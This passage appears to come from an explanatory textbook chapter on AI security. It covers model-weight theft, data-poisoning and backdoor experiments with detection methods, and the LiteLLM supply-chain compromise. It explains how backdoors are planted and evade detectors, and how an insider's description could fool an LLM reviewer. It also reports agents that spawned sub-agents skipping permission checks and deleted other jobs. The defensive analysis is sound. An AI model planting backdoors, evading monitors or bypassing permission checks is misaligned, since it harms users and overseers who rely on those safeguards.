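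A stolen copy of a model keeps some safeguards, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and that training is part of the weights. But whoever holds the weights can train them further, and weakening the refusals costs far less than building the model did. To run the model, the thief also needs enough computing power and knowledge of its architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights. The need for computing power may stop an amateur from running one of the largest models, but it won't stop a state or a large company.

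The developer cannot repair the stolen copy either. If it later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability, it can add a filter to its own service but not to the thief's copy.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND based its 2024 framework, *Securing AI Model Weights*, on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The framework lists 38 attack vectors, or routes towards the weights, in nine categories:

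- running unauthorised code through software flaws (4 vectors);
- misusing stolen or guessed credentials (4);
- breaking the access control system itself (4);
- going around that system, for example through a forgotten copy (3);
- attacks specific to AI, such as flaws in machine-learning software (5);
- reaching isolated networks, tapping lines or reading stray signals (3);
- physical entry, from planted devices to an armed break-in (7);
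- suppliers of equipment, code or services (3);
- people, through bribery, extortion or planted job candidates (5).

Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 listed attack methods somewhere. Twelve involve physical entry or pressure on people, so a company that spends its whole budget on network security leaves nearly a third of the methods unaddressed.

The experts rated how feasible each vector was for each of five classes of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. Each rating estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with basic protection. Eight vectors were probably infeasible for amateurs, professionals and criminal groups but feasible for states. A developer that has prepared only for criminals may not have considered those eight. RAND suspects its ratings understate the threat, because the public never hears of most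 operations by well-resourced states.

Each security level (SL) includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
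| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, interfaces that hinder copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, encryption in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

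The number of layers rises because RAND assumes that a strong attacker will know of a flaw or have some access that the defender has not foreseen. The layers only help if they are independent, so two controls that the same administrator account can unlock count as one layer.

RAND defines SL1 to SL4 by the attackers a system can "likely" stop, but it defines SL5 more weakly, by the attackers someone could plausibly claim the system stops. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Because their opinions differ so much, SL4 and SL5 are best read as informed proposals.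 No one has publicly reported testing them against the attackers they are meant to stop.

### Preparing for the top level

Some Security Level 5 (SL5) measures take years to build, so a developer that waits until it needs them will not have them in time. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, with over 50 participants from AI companies, data centres, chip providers and government. The project's goal is for American developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

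The first revision of the SL5 standard, from 2026, contains 43 controls in 10 families. To keep SL5 within reach for 2028 or 2029, its drafters chose controls with long lead times, such as building facilities, buying hardware and developing new skills within an organisation. A company cannot quickly rebuild a data centre or find a new source of trustworthy chips. The revision leaves out quicker measures, so meeting all 43 controls would not be enough to bring a developer to SL5.

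The SL5 Task Force expects that, on the current path, AI will automate much of AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The task force exists to promote SL5, so it has some reason to stress the urgency. Still, preparing early is a fairly inexpensive precaution compared with running a whole company at SL5 from now on.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

A thief who steals the methods behind a model, and not just its finished weights, may be able to build the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights. Using language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, they estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress cuts the computing power needed to an eighth, so the thief would still need data and chips, but far fewer chips.

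Their July 2026 RAND report identifies 44 attack vectors in nine categories and sets out five insight security levels against the same five classes of attacker. These levels build on the ones for weights, partly because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods used to make them.

The weights of a large model are a bulky file that a company can keep in a few places. A research insight may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and a visitor can read it off a screen. It also exists in many places, including notebooks, chat messages, test results and people's memories. Engineers can run a model without reading its weights, but researchers have to know an idea to use it, and they take that knowledge with them when they move to another company.

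Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that each person and computer system holds only part of it. At the lower levels, this means ordinary need-to-know rules. Level 3 adds formal classification of information, separated networks and a programme to detect insider threats. Levels 4 and 5 may require isolated rooms shielded against stray signals, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

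The framework does not specify which insights should get this treatment. A company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights. It would then be accepting the risk that a capable criminal group could learn how it trains its models.

### Fewer copies, fewer people

An attacker needs only the worst-guarded copy of the weights, so a developer must first find out how many copies exist. At SL2, RAND wants weights kept on servers and off employees' own devices, and at SL3 it wants central control of where they are stored. These requirements conflict with selling the model, because a popular service runs copies in many data centres, often ones that belong to other companies. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says protection is becoming harder partly because new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers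 whose security varies.

Most people who work with a model can do so without copying it, because they only need to send it inputs, measure its behaviour or train it further. RAND recommends software interfaces that allow such work but make it difficult to extract the weights. Its experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access. Some said that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A good interface eases this dispute, since many people who wanted direct access would no longer need it.

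AI agents need narrow access as well. The same commentary on Anthropic's report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but had no monitoring record to confirm it. It noticed the agents only because the jobs had disappeared, and an agent that copied a file would have left less obvious damage.

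Requiring a second person's approval protects against a single bad decision or stolen account. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights. A disgruntled engineer can no longer take the weights alone, and a hacker with one employee's login still has to get past another person. The rule offers less protection if approvers see dozens of requests a day and stop reading them. It fails if two colleagues conspire, or if an administrator can switch off the approval system alone.

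Anthropic lists several measures that make stolen logins less useful. Staff sign in with physical security keys, and only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights. Privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour. The systems also reject sensitive commands from unapproved network locations, so a thief with a valid login cannot run them from a home computer. These are ordinary measures, and a medium-sized firm such as the maker of the hospital's message sorter could adopt most of them.

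### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage and on their way across a network, but a processor has to decrypt them to calculate with them, and someone who controls the machine may then be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip keeps the contents of its memory encrypted and decrypts them only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The chip also has to prove which software it is running before it receives the key, so the developer can withhold the key from an altered machine.

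This matters most when a developer rents its computers. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that corporate spies within Amazon or Google could extract Claude's weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their employer's business and reputation. If so, Anthropic would be breaking its promise to withstand corporate espionage. The evidence is indirect. Anthropic was recommending security measures for data centres, and the post infers that the company's own data centres did not yet have them all. But the argument shows why a developer would want chips that keep its secrets from the data centre's owner.

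RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights, although in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for everyday use. With it, the developer has to trust the chip maker instead of the data centre. An attacker with the right equipment may still break the chip's physical protection or extract information from its timing or radio emissions. Confidential computing also does not protect the weights if the approved software lets an authorised user download them.

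### How long a theft takes

A large model takes longer to steal if its developer limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic uses such limits, the European Code suggests them, and RAND's SL4 calls for hardware to enforce them. Hardware enforcement matters because an intruder who has taken over a server could change a limit set in software.

The time needed to transfer model weights out of a network is the file's size in bits divided by the connection's speed in bits per second. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so transferring it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

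| Size of the weights | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 gigabytes (8 billion weights) | 21 minutes | 36 hours |
| 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 4 terabytes | 3.7 days | 370 days |

For the hospital's message sorter in the first row, even the strict limit gives the owner only a day and a half, so a theft that begins on a Friday evening could be over before anyone returns to work on Monday.

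A connection limited to 1 megabit per second can carry roughly 31,000 tokens of text every second, if a token takes about four bytes. A single server that only answers written questions could probably work within that limit. Images and video need much more bandwidth, and so does a developer that wants to copy its own new model to another data centre. A large service also has so many servers that their combined legitimate traffic could hide a theft. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some called them an extremely useful tool with little effect on normal use, while others called them both ineffective and severely harmful to normal use.

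The calculation also assumes that the thief uses a single channel and that the limit is always in force. With ten separate channels at 1 megabit per second each, a thief could copy a terabyte in nine days instead of 93. Storing each weight less precisely shrinks the file but somewhat reduces the model's quality. The limit doesn't protect a second copy on a system that has no limit, or stop someone from carrying the weights out on a one-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket. It also doesn't prevent someone from copying a model's abilities by querying it, since that doesn't require transferring the file.

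Above all, slowing a transfer is useful only if someone detects it. If a developer limits its traffic without monitoring it, the limit mostly protects against thieves who are unwilling to wait. RAND's scale allots about a year to a standard operation by a state intelligence service, and in that time an unnoticed channel at 1 megabit per second carries 3.9 terabytes. RAND also notes that most well-resourced intruders stay hidden for years.

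### Where developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Reuters carried the story but could not independently verify it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that both companies were at or just below SL3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both below SL3. The difference matters because a company below SL3 cannot count on stopping criminal syndicates or its own insiders. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied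 both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the rating's precision, because an outsider cannot easily see how many employees can reach the weights or whether the approval rule works in practice. But the missing information could lower the rating as easily as raise it, and Anthropic concedes the main point in its own documents.

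Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, which belongs to a different scale from RAND's. In February 2026, Anthropic excluded three groups from the attackers that ASL-3 should withstand: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-like resources, and sophisticated insiders. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, so an engineer of ordinary skill counts as sophisticated if the job involves those systems. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a company could fully meet Anthropic's target and still fall short of SL3, which is consistent with the reported rating.

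The August report kept the exclusions for state attackers and sophisticated insiders. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic stated that no developer of the most advanced models, itself included, could withstand such attackers. It also expects theft to become more attractive by comparison as it checks customers more strictly and makes its models harder to imitate from their answers. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the company also has an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and considers ASL-3 inadequate for it. European law is least clear about this kind of model because the company does not plan to sell it.

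On 22 September 2026, CBS News reported that outside researchers had broken into OpenAI. A break-in at a developer does not necessarily involve the theft of weights. In April 2026, according to the same commentary on the August report, contractors at outside vendors used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a digital key to several Anthropic models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. They could use that model for about two weeks but never reached the weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Cancelling the key ended the contractors' access, but it would not have done so if they had copied the weights.

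Both companies are trying to improve their security and have recruited from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets a July 2027 target for a broad programme of security improvements, which now includes the physical security of data centres. It also warns that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

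### What strict security costs

Isolating systems from outside networks slows research. Anthropic has built prototype isolated environments and runs ordinary work in them to measure the loss in productivity. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future, though it had put little effort into physical security to match. The roadmap gives no figure for the lost productivity, so it is hard to judge whether developers resist SL4 because they would lose too much productivity or because they dislike working under it.

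Strict security also makes failures last longer. At SL5, RAND would have a company keep outside devices off its isolated network even when engineers need one to fix a critical fault. The service then stays down until they find another way to fix it. A hospital might prefer a supplier with somewhat looser rules if that kept its message queue working.

Security spending goes on guards, separate facilities, specialised hardware and people who could earn well elsewhere. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies' spending on security does not match what they say about the risks, and that governments should require more. The companies' best justification for not spending more is competition. A developer that adopts RAND's SL4 alone may fall behind a rival with weaker security, which would then hold the most capable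 weights in the world. Anthropic's policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. That is at least one level above Anthropic's own reported rating. Competition helps explain that gap but only partly excuses it, since two-person approval and a proper register of copies cost little compared with training a large model. Competition is also the main argument for making the higher levels compulsory.

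Protecting weights and secrets reduces openness both inside and outside a company. Compartmentalising information keeps researchers from hearing about each other's mistakes and discoveries, and outsiders learn less about how well the defences work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten security controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Anthropic has a good reason, because a list of weaknesses would help a thief. But a statement that a company "limits outbound traffic" is of little use to readers who cannot tell whether a theft would take a day or three months.

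How much of this security is worthwhile depends on what a thief could do with the model. The firm behind the message sorter could aim for SL2, add a few controls against insiders, and spend the rest of its budget on protecting patients' messages. A company whose model could help someone attack power stations has a much stronger case for SL4, even if its researchers lose much of their working week.

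### Models with published weights

These measures cannot keep weights confidential once a developer has published them. RAND sees no further value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download, and it leaves such models out of its framework. Protecting the weights during development still matters, because a theft would take away the developer's choice of whether to publish. Publication is as irreversible as theft, so a developer has to judge the risks before it publishes.

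Freely available models also affect how much protection a closed model needs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary by a security blogger and not an Anthropic finding, offers the opinion that the freely circulating GLM 5.3 is as capable as the restricted Mythos 5. If so, a thief would gain little from stealing Mythos 5, which is the reasoning behind the European Code's exemption. But if GLM 5.3 is even a few months behind, security measures protect that lead.

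The firm still has other duties when a model's weights are public. If it builds its message sorter on a free model, it has to check that nobody has tampered with the file it downloads. If it then trains that model further on the hospital's old messages, the new weights may contain memorised parts of those messages, so the firm has to guard the weights as it would guard the messages.

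## Keeping training data and outside components free of tampering

An attacker who tampers with training data may not need to break into the developer's network, because the developer collects the altered data and trains the model on it. Developers also use finished models, software libraries and contractors' work, any of which someone could have altered before it arrived.

### How poisoned data changes a model

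During training, a language model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. A single document changes the weights very little, and other documents can cancel its effect.

If an attacker plants pages of nonsense in the training data, the clean text partly counteracts them, because both affect the model's predictions in the same situations. The model gets somewhat worse at everything, to a degree that depends largely on the share of nonsense in the data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies this general degradation by adding poison as a set share of the training tokens and measuring how well the models still predict clean text. A developer that runs ordinary accuracy tests will probably notice serious damage of this kind.

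A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular trigger. The poisoned documents pair that trigger with a behaviour, and if the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, almost nothing else in the data teaches the model to respond to it differently. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard ability tests, against 58.3 per cent for a clean model.

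General degradation of the hospital's message sorter would cause more wrong ratings of every kind, and a test on held-back messages would show it. A backdoor might make the sorter rate any message containing a certain phrase as routine. The same test would miss the backdoor unless one of the test messages contained the phrase.

### Why nobody can vet the open web

Checking which websites training data came from is not enough, because strangers can post on other people's pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a planted public comment would end up in training data. The study used saved copies of web pages, so it affected no real site.

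Of 181,857 pages, 3.4 per cent had comment sections. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13 per cent of all pages. Although small, this share is about twice Wikipedia's, which is 0.067 per cent of the documents in one large training collection. The filters removed planted comments only slightly more often than ordinary ones, of which 7.2 per cent passed. Advertisements also let outsiders put material on a page, but attackers could not use them because their content did not appear in the extracted text.

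### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports what were then the largest experiments on poisoning a model's initial training. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models read about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest read 260 billion tokens. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, read about 10 or 40 tokens per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and ran every combination of model size, training set size and number of poisoned documents three times.

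The researchers planted a harmless behaviour in which the model was supposed to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input. They tested each model on 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and measured the output's perplexity, a score that is low for predictable text and high for random text. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly garbled output. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

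The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to how well the attack worked.

The pattern also held for a different behaviour, switching from English to German, which the researchers planted in an existing model with 6.9 billion weights. It held again in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. There they taught one model to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result. For the language switch in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, they fitted a curve to the share *s* of triggered requests on which the attack worked:

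s = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

Here *n* is the total number of training examples and *b* is the number of poisoned ones. Each poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, so *s* rises quickly towards 1 as *b* grows, but falls only slowly as *n* grows. Increasing *n* from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for the same *s* by only about five. The constants are rounded and other curves fit nearly as well, so the formula predicts exact counts poorly.

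The experiment did not show whether the number stays constant in models with more than 13 billion weights. It also covered a fairly narrow range of training lengths, up to 40 tokens per weight. The hospital's model has only 8 billion weights, but if it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is nearly 1,900 tokens per weight.

Gibberish is also easy to teach. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or get around a model's safety training. The researchers also did not give their 72 models the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they tried a simulated version on their language-switching models, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training nearly removed it from the 6.9-billion-parameter model. However, those examples directly targeted the planted behaviour, and a real developer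 would not know which behaviour to correct.

### Why the number matters more than the percentage

Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the training data, often 0.1 per cent. That would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment for the 13-billion-parameter model, and about 9 million for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Collecting more data would protect developers only if attackers needed to control a percentage of it. If attackers need a fixed number of documents, a wider search of the web gives them more places to plant those documents.

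A fixed number of poisoned documents also makes spot checks nearly useless. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 260 million documents. A reviewer checking 10,000 at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones.

Filtering looks a little better. In this experiment, a filter that caught 60 per cent of 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant 25,000, and the filter would then have to catch more than 99 per cent of them.

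Anthropic argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers could already produce enough documents but had difficulty getting any particular page into the training set. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could always make that page longer. The attacker also has to act first, while the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. Both points are fair, but the second assumes that the defender has a test that can detect the tampering.

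### Harmful behaviour and later training

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested a much more realistic attack. They poisoned the initial training of models, then used only clean training to turn them into agents able to run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker.

The backdoor survived with 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned. When the trigger was ordinary text that might occur in a user's own request, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test requests. The rate was 51.9 per cent for the model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1 per cent for the one with 600 million. A rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it was much less effective, with a rate of 10.5 per cent for the largest model.

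Most of the tests used a fixed percentage, so they did not replicate the 250-document result. The closest comparison is a single run with 2,500 short documents, which together held about as much text as the 250 longer ones. That agent ran the command on 1.4 per cent of the test requests, again counting 32 attempts at each. A small number of documents may therefore be enough to cause gibberish but far too few for a dependable attack on an agent. Even a rate of 1.4 per cent is a concern, though, if thousands of people use the agent every day.

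Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that the attack was more effective on larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, with no trigger, and found that later training removed more of it from larger models. About 40 per cent of the effect remained in a model with 65 million weights, and less than 15 per cent in one with 709 million. The results may differ because a planted preference competes with all the other training data about the two companies, whereas a triggered behaviour does not. Neither team tested a model as large as those that leading developers sell.

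### Recording, checking and filtering the data

The earliest defence is the record of training data sources that the UK government recommends, which developers can check when someone reports a poisoned site. But a page from a respectable source can still contain a stranger's malicious comment, which the record would not show. Developers may also have to retrain the model to be sure of removing the effect of poisoned data, which is extremely expensive for a large model.

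Integrity checks compare a file's cryptographic hash with one computed earlier. They matter because many training datasets are only lists of web addresses, and whoever controls an address can change its contents after the curator has reviewed them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01 per cent of a well-known image dataset in this way for about $60. Comparing hashes detects such changes, but it can't detect poisoning that was already in the file when the first hash was computed.

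Most filters look for poor writing, the wrong language or repetition, so they tend to miss a poisoned page that reads like a normal one. A filter that looks for unusual strings will find some triggers, but it will also flag the serial numbers, misspellings and odd names that are common on the web. Some developers have a model rewrite their web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the cruder kinds of poison but kept about two thirds of the false claims they had planted, since rewriting is supposed to preserve meaning.

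### Comparing training runs

A developer with a trusted version of a model can train another version on the suspect data and compare the two. This is practical for updates to an existing model but rarely for initial training, because developers are unwilling to pay for a second large model just to check the first.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) tested whether a language model could detect backdoors from a program's one-page summary of the change in a model's weights. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates (85 per cent) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2 per cent). When the instructions described the suspicious behaviour as intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47. An insider who can write the description of an update could therefore probably get a backdoor past this reviewer.

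Even a low false-alarm rate matters when backdoors are rare. If one update in a thousand contained a backdoor, this reviewer would find eight or nine of the ten bad updates among 10,000, but it would also flag about 218 good ones. Fewer than one alarm in 25 would be real, and engineers who investigate 20 false alarms in a row may check the next one less carefully.

False-alarm rates also depend on how the clean models were trained. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the original measure wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller adjustments to the weights than usual. A corrected measure flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. For one model family, however, the alarm threshold is based on a single clean model.

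### Testing the finished model

A firm that downloads a model usually has neither the training data nor a clean version to compare it with. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner for this situation in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). It relies on models memorising some of their training text, and on backdoored models memorising the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text and collects the strings that recur. It then adds candidate triggers from these strings to ordinary questions and looks for signs of a backdoor, such as much less varied answers. Finally, it checks whether the best candidates change the model's behaviour.

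The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in five. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot test a model that a company offers only through an API. It also works best on backdoors with a fixed output. The researchers mostly tested fixed triggers, and an attacker who knows the method could train a backdoor to respond less readily to inputs that only resemble its trigger.

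Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. Countless harmless phrases change a model's behaviour, such as a request to answer in Spanish, so a search for any such phrase would raise many false alarms. Microsoft's scanner does not clearly contradict this. Its search assumes no knowledge of the attacker's aim, but its last step looks for a specific behaviour, which was a repeated answer in one test and insecure code in the other. To detect a backdoor that made the message sorter slightly less careful with one group of patients, someone would have to devise a new measure.

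*ToxScreen* (2026) describes a collection of about 800 backdoored models that the same team built. In tests reported by Hughes and colleagues, their best new method recovered the planted trigger 42 per cent of the time. An established method and the team's own variation on it never recovered the trigger, but they did find other phrases that got past the model's safety training. Those findings are still useful, because a model whose safety training is so easily bypassed deserves suspicion even if nobody finds the trigger.

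A tester who doesn't have a model's files can only look for a backdoor by prompting the model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed models' answers back to them as new prompts and found a trigger in 2.16 per cent of rounds, compared with 0.83 per cent when it repeated the same prompt. On one of the six models, neither approach found a trigger.

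| Test | What the tester needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* | Weights before and after an update | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 clean updates |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, corrected measure | Weight changes, plus clean models for comparison | All 50 in one run | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 clean models |
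| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, answers fed back | Only the ability to send prompts | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 2 of 1,185 rounds |

Each team tested its own backdoors, so their rates can't be used to rank the methods. Most of these backdoors were fairly simple. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors that monitor a model's internal activity for signs that a trigger is present. The detectors did well on a simple trigger, but two established detectors did little better than guessing when the trigger depended on context. The study's own method detected the context-dependent trigger nearly perfectly. Future attackers will no doubt test their backdoors against that method, and cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, some backdoors can evade every practical test.

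### What comes in from outside

A model downloaded from a sharing site poses two dangers, which Microsoft treats separately. First, the file may contain ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads it. Malware scanners check for such code, and some file formats avoid much of the problem by storing only numbers. Second, the weights may contain a backdoor, which a malware scanner will not detect because it involves no malicious code. Sharing sites make the second danger worse, since anyone can take a popular model, train it a little further and upload the result under a similar name.

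Software libraries run inside the developer's own systems, often with access to passwords and keys. Data contractors hire people to write examples and grade answers, usually for fine-tuning, which uses a small amount of data. In the language-switching experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough even among 100,000, and a few dishonest workers could write that many in a day.

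### The LiteLLM compromise

In March 2026, attackers reached AI companies through LiteLLM, a free library that lets a program send requests to many companies' models. According to *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist*, a group called TeamPCP first tampered with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws, on 19 March. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy without specifying a version, so it picked up the altered one, and the attackers stole the credentials that LiteLLM used to publish its releases. On 24 March they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. These searched each computer for cloud credentials, login keys and keys to AI services, according to BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise*.

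One victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to major AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, reports that Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have far more, and offered four terabytes for sale. According to the security blog PhantomCorgi (2026), the offer included source code, a user database, video interviews and passport scans. Mercor did not immediately answer questions about the claim, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*. Meta stopped working with Mercor, according to OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. Another such entry, OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations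 Worldwide* (2026), reports that the attack affected 434,000 automated software pipelines.

Two things seem to have limited the damage. The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to PhantomCorgi, and Noqta's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* relays LiteLLM's finding that only users who had installed or upgraded the library were at risk. A company that had pinned its version and did not upgrade that day would not have been affected. Forty minutes was still long enough to reach automated systems that always fetch the newest release.

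Keeping software at fixed versions can delay security repairs, because the newest release often repairs a known flaw. A developer that waits a week before each upgrade would have avoided the bad LiteLLM releases, but would also leave every newly discovered flaw open for a week. A sensible compromise is to wait by default and make exceptions for urgent repairs, but this requires someone to read the security notices, which small firms often neglect.

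The reported harm at Mercor was theft, but credentials that let someone copy training data often let them change it too. A customer would have been much less likely to notice a few dozen altered examples than four terabytes of data offered for sale. After a break-in at a contractor, a developer should therefore ask what leaked and also compare the data it received with earlier copies.

### Signatures and lists of components

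A digital signature lets a buyer check who published a file. The publisher computes the file's hash and signs it with a secret key. The buyer uses the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. A signature is stronger protection than a published hash alone, because an intruder who replaces a file on a website can often replace the hash beside it.

The signature proves where the file came from, but the file can still be harmful. The signature is valid even if a developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, or if attackers took over the signing system. TeamPCP published its malicious versions of LiteLLM with the project's credentials, and if the build system had signed releases automatically, it might well have signed those too. A signing key that requires a person's approval offers better protection, provided the person looks at what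 changed.

A software bill of materials lists each library in a product and its version. Those for AI products also list models and data sets. When a compromise is reported, a company with such a list can check within minutes whether it uses the affected version, even if the library came in as part of another library. The list doesn't reveal compromises that nobody has discovered yet, and it can omit the tools used to build the product. A complete list of LiteLLM's components would not have included Trivy, because Trivy scanned the library's code but wasn't part of it.

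The firm behind the message sorter can do most of this cheaply. It can download its base model from the original developer, check the signature, use fixed versions of its libraries and keep a read-only copy of the hospital's labelled messages. Neither the firm nor the original developer can prove that the base model has no backdoor. For that remaining risk, the firm depends on the nurse who also reads the messages the sorter marks as routine.

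## Attacks through what a deployed model reads

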